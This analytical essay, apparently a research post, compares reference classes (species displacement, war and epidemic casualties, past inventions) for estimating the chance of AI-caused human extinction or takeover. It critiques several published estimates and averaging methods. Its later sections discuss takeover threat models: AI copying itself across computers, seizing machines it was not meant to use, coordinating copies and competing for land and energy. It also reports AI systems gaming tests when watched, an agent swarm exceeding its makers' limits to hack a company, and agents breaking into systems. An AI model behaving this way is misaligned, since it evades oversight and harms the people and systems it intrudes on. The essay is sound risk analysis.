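Clams and brachiopods were the standard example of a more capable newcomer displacing an established group. Brachiopods look like clams but are not closely related to them. They were once far more common than they are today, and clams now greatly outnumber them. If clams had gradually displaced them, the number of brachiopod genera should have fallen as the number of clam genera rose. Stephen Jay Gould and C. Bradford Calloway tested this in 1980 and found that the two numbers tended to rise and fall together. Most of the change came at once, in the mass extinction about 252 million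 years ago, which killed far more brachiopods than clams. They concluded that the two groups had largely not affected each other.

Later work gives competition a larger role. In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues reported that new brachiopod genera appeared faster when more clams were dying out, which suggests that clams had been holding brachiopods back. Competition could explain why brachiopods never recovered, but not why they collapsed.

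The joining of North and South America is closer to an encounter between newcomers and residents. Mammals crossed in both directions, mostly in the last 3 million years, and those from the north were much more successful. Juan Carrillo and colleagues reported in 2020 that the imbalance arose mainly because South American mammals died out at an unusually high rate, leaving fewer to spread north. An older explanation is that northern mammals were better competitors. Northern predators may have caused some of the extinctions, but the climate was also changing, and we can't tell from the extinction rate alone how much each contributed.

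There is at least one good case for competition. Daniele Silvestro and colleagues concluded in 2015 that competitors, including early cats, helped drive two of the three main branches of the dog family in North America to extinction. Each branch contained many species and took millions of years to disappear, so even here the chance that a given species died out in a given century was tiny.

### What a newcomer needs to cause an extinction

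*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* draws on the record to give two conditions for a newcomer to wipe out an established species. The species must have had no chance to adapt to the newcomer, and the newcomer must not depend on it.

The first condition explains why most predators never wipe out their prey. When predators and prey evolve together, a better hunter kills more of the slow or careless animals, and the survivors pass on their defences.

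Australia illustrates the second condition. Cats and foxes can live on rabbits, which people also introduced, so the predators stayed numerous even when native mammals became rare. After biological control reduced the number of rabbits, cats and foxes declined too, and some native mammals returned to places they had lost.

Extinction is possible, but not likely, when a native species is unused to a newcomer that does not depend on it. Many of the 37,000 introduced species must have met such natives, yet very few are known to have caused an extinction. Local circumstances matter too. The sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal, helped cause the collapse of anchovy populations in the Black Sea by eating their food, but it had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

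Like an island species, people have never had to adapt to a more capable newcomer. But they live almost everywhere and number in the billions, which makes them more like a continental species in that respect. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips would not meet the second condition.

### What "more capable" means

Each of these records uses a different idea of capability, and none of them measures intelligence.

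| Record | What made the newcomer "more capable" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans and large mammals | Cooperation, tools and a varied diet | 52% of species of 45 kg and over died out |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals | Unknown, perhaps a small advantage in survival | Neanderthals died out |
| All established introduced species | Able to survive and breed in a new place | About 1 in 170 caused a known local extinction |
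| Cats and foxes in Australia | Able to catch prey with poor defences | Up to about 9% of mammal species died out |
| Clams and brachiopods | Later success | Most of the change came in a mass extinction |
| Northern mammals in South America | Later success | Many native mammals died out, for uncertain reasons |

In the last two rows, the only evidence that the newcomers were more capable is that they did better. A rate based on these cases would be circular, because any newcomer that failed would not count as more capable.

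Steinhardt looked for data on whether more intelligent species tend to wipe out less intelligent ones, and found none. The closest was a 2022 study in which Dembitzer and colleagues claim that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the prehistoric extinctions. That is mildly reassuring for humans, the most intelligent animals. But even the most intelligent of those mammals was far less intelligent than the people it met, and most of the largest species died out anyway.

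## How much does the choice of class change the estimate?

Switching from the casualty record to the species record usually raises the estimate of extinction risk, but choices within each class can change it far more. Over 50 years, estimates can range from under 0.1% to 67% using the species record, and from zero to about 4% using the casualty record. The result depends on how a forecaster turns each record into a probability and then averages the answers. Freitas-Groff's 2023 calculations for the species record show how much each step matters.

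### From lost species to a probability

Freitas-Groff starts with Barnosky's finding that about 50% of large mammal species died out after humans arrived. Because he knows of no other intelligent animal that has caused extinctions, he also calculates averages for wider groups that include humans. There are eight living species of great ape. If humans wiped out 50% of large mammal species and the other seven apes wiped out none, the average for a great ape is 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%.

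He repeats the calculation for genera, dividing by the four great ape genera and the 72 primate genera. He does the same with the losses among large and medium-sized mammals and with the share of all mammal species that he expects to die out within a century.

| Record | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large mammal genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
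| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

His remaining figures come from introduced species. He uses the study of 220 islands by Blackburn and colleagues to estimate that each predatory mammal species introduced to an island raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. Introduced plant-eating mammals have no effect in his table. He estimates that invasive mammals in general each eliminate about 0.31% of species. He does not divide these figures, since they are already averages over many newcomers.

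### Does it make sense to average humans with other apes?

Some reduction in the estimate is reasonable, because people chose humans as the example partly for the damage humans did. But the number of ape species is a poor guide to how large the reduction should be.

Dividing by eight means assuming that a superhuman AI has a 1 in 8 chance of being as destructive as humans were and a 7 in 8 chance of being as harmless as an orangutan. Dividing by 450 lowers the chance that it resembles humans to about 0.2%. We can't test these assumptions about AI by counting apes. In 2017 biologists recognised a third species of orangutan, which raised the number of great ape species from seven to eight. By this method, that lowered the estimated AI risk from 7.1% to 6.25%. Counting the same animals by genus instead of species doubles the chance that AI resembles humans, from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4.

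A superhuman AI would be more capable than humans by definition, so averaging the harm done by humans with the harm done by less capable species is a poor way to estimate the harm it could do. Freitas-Groff recognises this problem. He says the harm done by humans may be a special case, but humans are also the most intelligent species, so AI could be more dangerous to us than we were to other animals.

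The lorry comparison assumes that humans were destructive because of their intelligence, just as a lorry strains a bridge because of its weight. Someone who doubts this has good reason to want a figure lower than 50%. The 0.3% to 0.6% for introduced mammals is a better basis for that figure than the primate average, because introduced mammals reached new places, while most lemurs and monkeys never had the chance to wipe out an unfamiliar species.

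A forecaster could also adjust the 50% upwards. Losses were heavier in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and Freitas-Groff likens this to the worry that AI might improve too fast for people to adapt. Anyone who expects AI to improve that fast could reasonably start from his figure for those continents, 62–80%.

### Converting prehistory into AI time

Freitas-Groff uses two clocks to decide how much of human prehistory an AI would fit into ten or 50 years.

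Using the calendar clock means treating AI as no faster than a biological species. Humans caused no extinctions in the first 50 years of their existence, so every figure drawn from the human record becomes zero. He considers an exact zero unrealistic, but thinks the approach captures the important possibility that an AI would need real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people.

The computing clock measures time by the amount of computation done. The human total is an estimate of the computations one brain performs, multiplied by the number of people who had lived by the time the large mammals had disappeared. The equivalent period for AI is the time AI systems would take to perform as many computations. If the human total were 1,000 units, an AI industry that performed 200 units a year would reach it in five years, so the whole wave of extinctions would fit within the AI's first decade.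 At 20 units a year, it would take 50 years.

Because nobody knows how fast AI computing will grow, he calculates the chance that AI passes the human total in time. For the prehistoric extinctions, that chance is 24.7% within ten years, and multiplying it by the 50% loss gives a ten-year figure of about 12%. He treats it as certain within 50 years, so the 50-year figure stays at 50%.

He then averages the two clocks. He says he weights them equally when estimating resources, but his extinction figures seem to give the computing clock about 75% of the weight, since the 50-year mean is three quarters of the all-time mean. With equal weights, the 50-year mean would be about a third lower.

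The forecast behind the computing clock is out of date. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the computing needed to train it with the computing done by brains. She gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by about 2050, but by 2022 she had moved that date to about 2040. An earlier arrival would mean less computing was available at the start, while faster growth would let AI catch up sooner, so it isn't clear whether a new forecast would raise or lower the ten-year figures. The 50-year figures depend less on the forecast.

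A more basic problem with the computing clock is that the mammoths' extinction depended on people reaching each continent and growing in number, as well as on thinking. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If disasters kept pace with economic growth, each recent decade should have had far more of them, but he sees no sign of this in his data. Faster growth doesn't necessarily speed up everything else, so the computing clock may run too fast.

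### What the other classes give

Freitas-Groff summarises each class with two averages. The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. The *geometric mean* multiplies the values together and takes a root, so small values have much more influence. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 1%. He weights the figures by how plausible he finds them and gives less weight to near-duplicates.

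For the displacement class, his summary gives a 50-year arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.52%, but his section on species gives 8.24% and 0.91%. The summary's ten-year and all-time arithmetic means are also about a fifth lower than those in the species section. He doesn't explain the mismatch, but he may have changed the weights and updated only one set of tables.

He compares these results with published estimates for other suggested threats to humanity's survival, including biological attacks, nuclear war, asteroids and exploding stars. Their arithmetic mean over 50 years is 0.0054%, less than a thousandth of the 6.69% for species. But the 0.0054% includes the chance that these rare events don't happen at all, whereas the 6.69% assumes that superhuman AI has arrived. He also calculates a mean of 0.12% per event, using biological attacks and asteroids. The matching figure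 for species, over all time, is 8.91%, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about 70.

Another class consists of inventions that people might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None did, so the answer depends heavily on what he assumes before looking at the record. He starts from a standard assumption, called a Jeffreys prior, which puts the chance at 50% when there are no past cases. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

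1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*)

Freitas-Groff's estimate is 5% when he counts nine broad categories of invention and about 0.6% when he counts 81 individual inventions. The weighted mean, which includes a third count, is 3.9%. He thinks this is too high because it ignores everything else we know about how hard it is to wipe out humanity. Nine safe inventions are also weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

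He gives little weight to his last two classes, product defects and accidents involving existing AI, when estimating extinction risk. The defects include car recalls, which affect 58.5% of models within 50 years, but very few recalled cars kill their owners. AI accidents had killed too few people for him to fit a reliable curve. His geometric mean for these accidents, 0.139% over 50 years, is higher than the stated maximum of 0.104%, which is impossible. The maximum appears to be the ten-year value, copied without adjustment.

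### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main results on a 50-year basis. The casualty figures come from extending the curves for past disasters to the death of everyone, then converting each yearly risk to a 50-year risk. The first three species figures use only the computing clock.

| Class | Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Large mammal genera, humans alone | 67% |
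| Displacement | Large mammal species, humans alone | 50% |
| Displacement | Large mammal species, average primate | 0.11% |
| Displacement | Arithmetic mean | 6.69% (or 8.24%) |
| Displacement | Geometric mean | 0.52% (or 0.91%) |
| Casualty | Epidemics, power law | about 4%, probably too high |
| Casualty | Wars, famines and epidemics, 1/*r* rule | about 1% |
| Casualty | Wars, power law | about 0.6% |
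| Casualty | Wars, median of 100 curves | about 3 in a trillion |
| Casualty | Wars, generalised Pareto | 0 |
| Known extinction threats | Arithmetic mean | 0.0054% |
| Earlier inventions | Arithmetic mean | 3.9% |

Moving from the 1/*r* rule for casualties to the arithmetic mean for species multiplies the estimate by about seven. Within the displacement class, moving from the average primate to humans alone multiplies it by 450. Within the casualty class, replacing the median curve for wars with the power law multiplies it by about 2 billion.

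The estimates from the two classes also overlap. The geometric mean for species gives 0.52%, which is lower than the 1% that a forecaster could get from wars, famines and epidemics. So we can't tell whether a forecaster's estimate will be high or low just from knowing which class they prefer.

The choice of class still matters despite the overlap. Nothing in the casualty record gives a figure near 50%, and a forecaster who relies on humans' effect on large mammals will be far more worried than one who uses any of the casualty figures. Freitas-Groff found that, of the records he considered, only the one for large mammals put the chance of extinction in the mid-to-high double digits. Someone whose estimate is 50% or more therefore needs either that record or strong evidence specific to AI to support it.

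### Averaging across classes

Freitas-Groff's estimates across all his classes have an arithmetic mean of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.032%. He describes these as chances of extinction by 2070, but his species figures cover the 50 years after superhuman AI appears, so the risk by 2070 should be lower if such AI arrives late or never.

The same evidence gives results more than a hundredfold apart because the two averages treat low estimates differently. Suppose a forecaster gives the displacement class 10% of the weight, using its 6.69%, and gives known extinction threats 90%, using their 0.0054%. What follows is arithmetic on Freitas-Groff's figures, not a result he reports. The arithmetic average is

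0.1 × 6.69% + 0.9 × 0.0054% ≈ 0.67%

For the geometric average, the forecaster first converts each probability *p* into odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This gives 0.0717 and 0.000054. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

0.0717^0.1 × 0.000054^0.9 ≈ 0.00011

or a probability of about 0.011%, one sixtieth of the arithmetic result. The table repeats both calculations for other weights.

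| Weight on the displacement class | Arithmetic average | Geometric average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

Someone who is 90% sure that the species comparison is wrong still ends up with a tenth of its estimate if they use arithmetic averaging, but with only about twice the figure for known threats if they use geometric averaging.

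Arithmetic averaging is right when exactly one of the estimates is correct and we don't know which. Suppose you eat a wild mushroom that has a 10% chance of belonging to a species that kills one person in ten and a 90% chance of belonging to one that kills one in 100,000. If 1,000 people did the same, about 100 would eat the dangerous species and about 10 of them would die, so your risk is about 1%. The geometric average is 0.0025%, which is far too low.

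Geometric averaging works better than arithmetic averaging when a very low estimate reflects strong evidence that the other person lacks. For example, two doctors estimate the chance that a patient has a rare disease. One has seen only the symptoms and says 10%. The other has also seen a scan that shows no sign of the disease and says 0.1%. Arithmetic averaging gives about 5%, and that would barely change if the scan had justified 0.001% instead. Geometric averaging gives about 1% with the original scan and 0.1% with the stronger one, so the result partly reflects how convincing the scan was.

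Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* examines when each rule matches what people would believe if they shared all their evidence. In its example, two people start with the same beliefs about a coin that may be biased. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so they should think the coin is roughly fair. If they take the arithmetic average of their probabilities for each possible bias, they conclude that the coin probably favours one side strongly. Geometric averaging correctly leads them to conclude that the coin is roughly fair, though with less confidence than the 200 tosses would justify.

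However, if the two people share only their probability that the next toss will be heads, about 70% and 30%, the arithmetic average gives the correct answer, 50%. A base rate is more like a prediction about the next toss than a set of beliefs about the coin, which is some reason to average base rates arithmetically. But Pettigrew and Weisberg's result assumes that both people watched the same coin, and very different processes produce wars and extinctions.

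The choice of averaging rule matters much less when the estimates are close. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which favours arithmetic averaging, gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The arithmetic average is 5.5%, while averaging the odds geometrically gives 3.2%. Reference classes for AI can give estimates that differ a thousandfold, so the averaging rule can matter more than the weight given to each class.

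Arithmetic averaging usually makes more sense when the disagreement is about which class to use. The figure for known threats is low mainly because large asteroids and exploding stars are rare, which is no evidence about how dangerous an AI would be once it existed. That figure therefore shouldn't pull the whole estimate down, as it can in a geometric mean. One of the known threats in Freitas-Groff's list, the collapse of the vacuum of space, has a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁶⁰, and this entry alone would push an equally weighted geometric mean of the 16 yearly estimates below 10⁻⁴⁰. He avoids the problem by replacing estimates of zero, which this one effectively is, with the next smallest estimate.

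Arithmetic averaging has the opposite weakness, because a comparison with a high rate can dominate the result even if it gets little weight. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models, so giving that rate 5% of the weight would add nearly 3 percentage points to the estimated risk of human extinction. The weights therefore need to be realistic, and some comparisons should get almost none.

### Averaging the curves for wars

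The same problem arises with Grilo's estimate for wars, a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 16 trillion, which is the median of 100 curves. Stephen Clare had estimated a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he accepted that his figure was too high, but he thought Grilo's was so low that something must have gone wrong, and he preferred some kind of mean to the median.

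Grilo replied that a single curve can largely determine the mean. The 33 best-fitting curves all gave yearly risks below 1 in a trillion, but the 34th gave 0.0219%. Including it raised the mean to about 1 in 155,000 a year, an increase of roughly eight orders of magnitude. He thought the 34th curve should have much less weight than the others, and perhaps almost none. Using the geometric mean wouldn't help, because the best-fitting curve gives exactly zero, which would make the geometric mean zero too.

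Grilo is right that equal weights are arbitrary, but a forecaster would have to give the 34th curve a weight of less than 1 in 2 billion to bring its contribution down to the level of the other 33. The curves fit the data almost equally well, so the record doesn't justify such a low weight.

In the same exchange, Grilo wrote that a yearly risk of extinction from AI as low as his figure for wars "would not make sense". He would assess the risk of extinction from AI separately from the risk of extinction from a war between great powers. The smallest numbers in the casualty class therefore don't reflect even Grilo's own view of AI risk well.

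### Takeover

Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of the world's resources a superhuman AI would control. Over 50 years, his overall means are about 16% and 26%. The arithmetic means for the separate classes are:

| Class | What it measures | Mean after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other species | Share of resources that a capable species takes | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 13.7% |
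| Governments and companies | Share of resources that organisations control | 20% |
| Existing AI | Share of the economy that AI could automate | 30.5% |

What he chooses to measure affects these figures even more than the extinction figures. Humans use about half of the world's land, but people and their livestock make up only 4% of the weight of all animals and 0.016% of the weight of all living things. He includes all of these measures and again averages humans with other apes and primates.

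Some of the takeover numbers also look wrong. The 30.5% for existing AI is below the lowest estimate he reports for that class, 34.3%. The overall 50-year geometric mean of 26% matters more, because it is the top of his headline range. The same mean is 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for all time, so the 50-year figure should probably lie between them. He may have misplaced a decimal point, since 2.6% would fit.

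Even with that correction, the estimate for takeover is much higher than the one for extinction. The arithmetic mean is about four times as high, and the corrected geometric mean would be about 80 times as high. Freitas-Groff concludes that the possibility of AI controlling the future without killing everyone deserves more worry than he had expected.

But most of the takeover figures are shares of resources, not probabilities, so they don't show that a takeover is four or 80 times as likely as extinction. A 20% share could mean a 20% chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls a fifth. AI's share could also grow without humans losing control. If a company used AI for most of its work, AI's share of the economy would rise even if human managers still made every important decision. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that what he calls takeover could in theory increase humanity's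 potential.

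## Is a more intelligent AI more like a rival species than a war or a plague?

An AI that was more capable than people and pursued its own goals would resemble a rival species more than a war or a plague. But people are very different from most of the species that died out, because they can recognise a danger and organise against it. Records of wars and plagues are better evidence of how people do this than records of extinctions.

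### Gorillas and second species

Bostrom uses a comparison with gorillas to argue that a machine with a better brain could come to dominate humans. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate because they have cleverer brains. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow them.

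Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, turned the comparison into a longer argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He claims that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
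2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

The argument needs all four steps to hold. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. Ngo gives no such figures, but he is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He also separates how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. He borrows an example from Russell, saying that a message saying aliens will arrive within a century would justify serious preparation, even if people doubted the message or didn't know whether the aliens were hostile.

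Carlsmith's two-line version of the argument is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He likes it as a quick way to explain the worry but doesn't treat it as proof.

Recent versions of the argument are often blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In a talk reported in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that humans consider themselves more intelligent than chickens and so don't think chickens deserve rights.

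Bostrom, Russell and Ngo make a claim about who controls the future, while Yudkowsky and Soares make one about who survives. The case of gorillas is good evidence only for the claim about control.

### A test for choosing the class

A case belongs in a reference class if it shares the causes that produced the outcomes in that class. General resemblance is not enough. Suppose a fire brigade wants to predict how often electric bicycles will catch fire. It should look at phones, which sometimes catch fire because of their lithium batteries, since electric bicycles have these batteries too. Ordinary bicycles look much more like electric ones but almost never burn. They would be a better guide to how often electric bicycles collide with cars, because both use the same roads.

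The test also applies to whatever limited past damage. Phone fires are small partly because phone batteries are small, so the brigade would underestimate the damage from a bicycle fire if it assumed the same limit.

Steinhardt reasons in a similar way in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. Many technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe, so he doesn't think that being new makes a technology dangerous. He looks instead for technologies that share properties with the causes of past catastrophes and extinctions. Apart from natural disasters, he finds two main groups of causes:

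- *Self-replicating organisms that the victims are not adapted to*, such as new diseases and invasive species.
- *Coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power*, who fight wars, overhunt animals and destroy habitats.

Grouping the examples by cause puts plagues with rats invading an island and wars with the hunting of mammoths, so each group includes examples from both reference classes.

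Steinhardt thinks AI has properties from both groups, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and probably learn to coordinate. He adds that it could cause political unrest by displacing workers, and could help people make dangerous pathogens. But AI research could also help with famines and climate change, and greater prosperity could reduce unrest. He gives these benefits less weight because many technologies have offered them, while almost none could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

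Steinhardt uses the historical rate to estimate a 5% chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. He therefore thinks AI is about twice as likely to cause such a disaster as all historical causes combined. But the 10 points are his own judgement. He did not calculate them from either record, and they are not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

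The table applies the test to four properties. The last column describes the AI in Ngo's argument, a hypothetical system much more capable than people.

| Property | Wars | Plagues | Modern humans among other animals | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals and plans around resistance | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, if it is an agent |
| Copies itself and spreads | No | Yes, within days | Yes, over generations | Yes, wherever computers can run it |
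| Needs the same resources as its victims | Yes | No, it feeds on the victims | Partly | Partly |
| Is far more capable than its victims | Seldom | No | Yes | Yes, by assumption |

### Goals and resistance

Germs can't plan. They can evolve resistance to a drug, but only because chance mutations that help them survive it become more common. If people stop drinking from a contaminated well, the cholera bacteria in it can't look for another way to reach them. Human hunters can plan around obstacles. If a herd avoids one valley, they can follow it to the next, dig a pit or set fire to the grass.

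An AI pursuing a goal could also predict what people would do to stop it. ABC Color reports that Hinton worries AI systems will detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour to pass. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

This distinguishes AI from a plague but not from a war, because enemy generals plan too. The difference from war is in the goals. Rulers have usually wanted subjects, labour or surrender, all of which require survivors. An AI might have none of these goals, although one that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive.

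Critics object that this treats software as if it had human desires. Ngo accepts that he may have relied too much on such reasoning. He also points out that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. An AI could be very intelligent without that drive, and then it would not behave like a rival species.

But an AI may not need such a drive to resist interference. An agent will often do better at an ordinary task by getting around whatever blocks its way, and people who want useful agents train them to overcome obstacles. There is some evidence of this from 2026, when a swarm of AI agents went beyond the limits their makers had set and hacked the technology company Hugging Face, according to Ajker Patrika's report that year on an interview Hinton gave to The Guardian. Some people took this as a warning of worse to come, while others replied that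 the agents were only following instructions. The incident shows that agents can act together beyond the limits set for them, but it doesn't show that they have lasting goals of their own or want to harm people.

In Egan's article, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel calls the models in such incidents "amoral" rather than evil, and says they were just trying to complete their goals. This is a good reply to fears of a malicious machine, but it won't much reassure someone who relies on the species record, because the people who killed the last giant sloths weren't trying to wipe out the species either.

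The victims' response matters as much as the newcomer's plans. Mammoths could develop new defences only slowly, mostly through evolution, while people can learn about a threat and change their behaviour within days. During epidemics they isolate the sick and develop vaccines, and during wars they form alliances and build shelters. The human casualty record reflects these responses, whereas the extinction record of large mammals comes from animals that could do nothing similar.

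The species record has newcomers more like AI than a war or a plague is, while the casualty record has human victims. Neanderthals come closest to combining the two, since they made tools and hunted in groups like us, but one or two such cases can't provide a reliable rate.

People would also have to notice the threat in time. They usually notice a war at once, but a slow loss of land or influence could go on for decades before anyone treated it as an emergency.

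### Copying and spread

Something that starts small can cause worldwide damage only if it can spread. Germs and rats spread by reproducing, and so did the hunters who entered the Americas. AI can spread much faster because copying software takes little time. A human population that doubles every 25 years grows from 1,000 to about a million in 250 years, but an AI would grow that much in ten hours if it could double its copies every hour.

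But each copy needs a computer. Rats can turn grain into more rats, and a virus uses its host's cells to make more viruses, but copying a program doesn't create another machine to run it on. If the world had enough suitable computers for 10 million copies, the AI in the example would fill them in about 14 hours. After that, its numbers could grow only as fast as someone built more computers. Large AI systems also need specialised chips, many of which are in data centres whose owners can cut the power.

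A defender of the comparison can reply that a few million copies might be enough if each could do the work of several skilled people without rest. An AI might also take over computers it wasn't supposed to use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models or agents had hacked into other systems, according to Egan. But these incidents are evidence only of break-ins, and running a large model on someone else's computer for months without the owner noticing is much harder.

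An AI's spread also matters less if its copies can't work together. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt notes that humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. He thinks researchers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size if they can solve some remaining technical problems. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since laws, money and chains of command already let millions of strangers work together in an army or a hospital system. AI copies could still have an advantage if each could pass on everything it learned, which people can't do. But identical copies would have the same weaknesses, so a method that disabled one might disable them all.

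In how it could spread, AI resembles a plague about as much as a species. Its copies could spread as fast as an infection, but they wouldn't slow down for lack of new people to infect, though a shortage of computers might slow them.

### Land, energy and materials

Humans and elephants could live in the same region without needing much of the same food. Some people think AI would be a closer competitor because its niche would overlap with ours more than the elephant's did. An AI industry needs electricity, land for data centres and power stations, and metals that people also use. If AI did most kinds of human work, it would also compete with us for income and influence.

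But AI doesn't eat, so it doesn't need land to grow food, and it could operate in deserts or cold regions where few people live. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals in the same valleys, but AI and humans wouldn't have to overlap that closely.

Partial overlap can still be dangerous if one side keeps growing, because an overlap that starts small may not stay small. Suppose data centres, power stations and mines for AI occupied 1% of the world's land, and the area doubled every five years. They would occupy about 16% after 20 years and all of it after about 33. People would stop this if they could, and shortages of chips or materials might slow the growth much earlier.

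Different needs can also make a newcomer more dangerous. People who clear a forest still need breathable air and a tolerable climate, so they have some reason to protect these conditions, which other animals also need. A machine needs neither crops nor oxygen, which corrodes metal, so an AI indifferent to people would have no reason of its own to preserve either.

The resource argument is therefore weaker than a comparison with Neanderthals would suggest. The closest historical process is the destruction of wild animals' habitats, in which a newcomer converts land to its own purposes without needing what the animals eat. Wars are a poor match even when armies fight over land, because the winners usually want to farm it, tax it or live on it. Plagues are a worse match because pathogens use their victims' bodies as the resource.

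### The size of the capability gap

In most wars, both sides have the same kind of brain and can usually understand what the other is trying to do. An AI much more intelligent than people could make plans that people didn't understand. Hinton says in ABC Color that machines may understand things we can't, just as "rats will never understand prime numbers".

A gap in intelligence that looks small at first can have large effects. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) attributes the leap in our ancestors' abilities to "relatively minor changes" in the size and organisation of their brains. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recounts how Yudkowsky used the difference between humans and chimpanzees in 2017 to answer the AI researcher François Chollet. Humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but much smarter, and they control the future of life on Earth in a way that chimpanzees don't.

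Rats are an awkward example for anyone predicting extinction, though, because they live in nearly every city despite never having understood prime numbers. A reader of The Argument, commenting on a review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, makes the same objection using *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. People would be better off without it but are nowhere near eliminating it. The reader adds rats, pigeons and poison ivy, and says that Yudkowsky prefers to talk about horses, whose numbers people mostly control.

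One reply is that humans are less like mosquitoes than like the animals that died out. Mosquitoes are small and breed quickly, so a population can recover within weeks, while humans take decades to replace their losses. The extinction figures support this reply, since under 1% of the smallest mammal species died out, compared with over half of the large ones. Humans do have other advantages, including shelters, stored food and the ability to work out what is killing them. The mosquito example shows that even a vast advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee success, but it is poor evidence that humans would survive.

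The size of the intelligence gap between two species is a poor predictor of extinction. Neanderthals disappeared even though modern humans may have had only a small advantage over them, while mice thrived despite an enormous one. Chickens, Hinton's own example, are among the most numerous birds in the world because people breed them for food. A large gap is a better predictor of control than of extinction. When humans take an interest in a less intelligent animal, they usually decide where it lives and how many exist, though pests are an exception.

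Hinton's example of a less capable side with influence is a baby whose mother responds to its cries. He argues that developers should try to give AI a similarly deep concern for people. The example shows that a gap in intelligence doesn't determine what the more intelligent side will want, although evolution gave mothers their instincts and developers would have to produce something like them deliberately.

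### Did intelligence do the work?

If the species comparison rests on intelligence, intelligence should explain what humans did to other species. *AI risk management navigating myths and realities* (Campanella, 2024) gives the simple version of this history, in which humans developed much bigger brains than gorillas and so came to dominate the world.

Brains can't fully explain why human production has grown faster over time. Bostrom writes that a few hundred thousand years ago, humans took about a million years to increase production enough to feed another million people. By 5000 BC, after the spread of farming, they needed only two centuries. By 2014, the world economy was growing by that amount every 90 minutes. Human brains changed little between 5000 BC and 2014, so something else caused the later acceleration. Bostrom attributes it to knowledge accumulated over generations and to larger,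 denser populations, which produced more ideas, spread them faster and supported specialists.

Knowledge and cooperation explain the loss of the mammoths and giant sloths better than large populations do, because thinly spread hunters killed many large animals before farming began. Modern humans had existed for at least 150,000 years before most of the extinctions, so a bigger brain was not enough by itself, unless brains later changed in ways that skulls don't reveal. The hunters could teach their children to make spears, use fire and plan hunts. Researchers who study the Neanderthals also tend to think modern humans' social advantages mattered more than their cognitive ones.

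This weakens any argument that moves directly from greater intelligence to extinction, but AI might have the other advantages too. It learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it would begin with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expects copying, learning from one another and self-improvement to be important as AI passes the human level. On this view, it would take many AIs working together to displace people, much as it took many humans to displace mammoths.

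Another difference is that mammoths had no culture. Humans could share new hunting methods with their neighbours, but mammoths had no comparable way to spread new defences. People facing AI would have libraries, governments, armies and billions of minds, and could use less capable AI systems to help them. To have a similar advantage over people, an AI would need to be far better than they are at accumulating knowledge and cooperating. Someone who expects this can still use the species record, but needs to support that expectation with evidence about AI, not the history of mammoths.

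### Which class would Grilo use?

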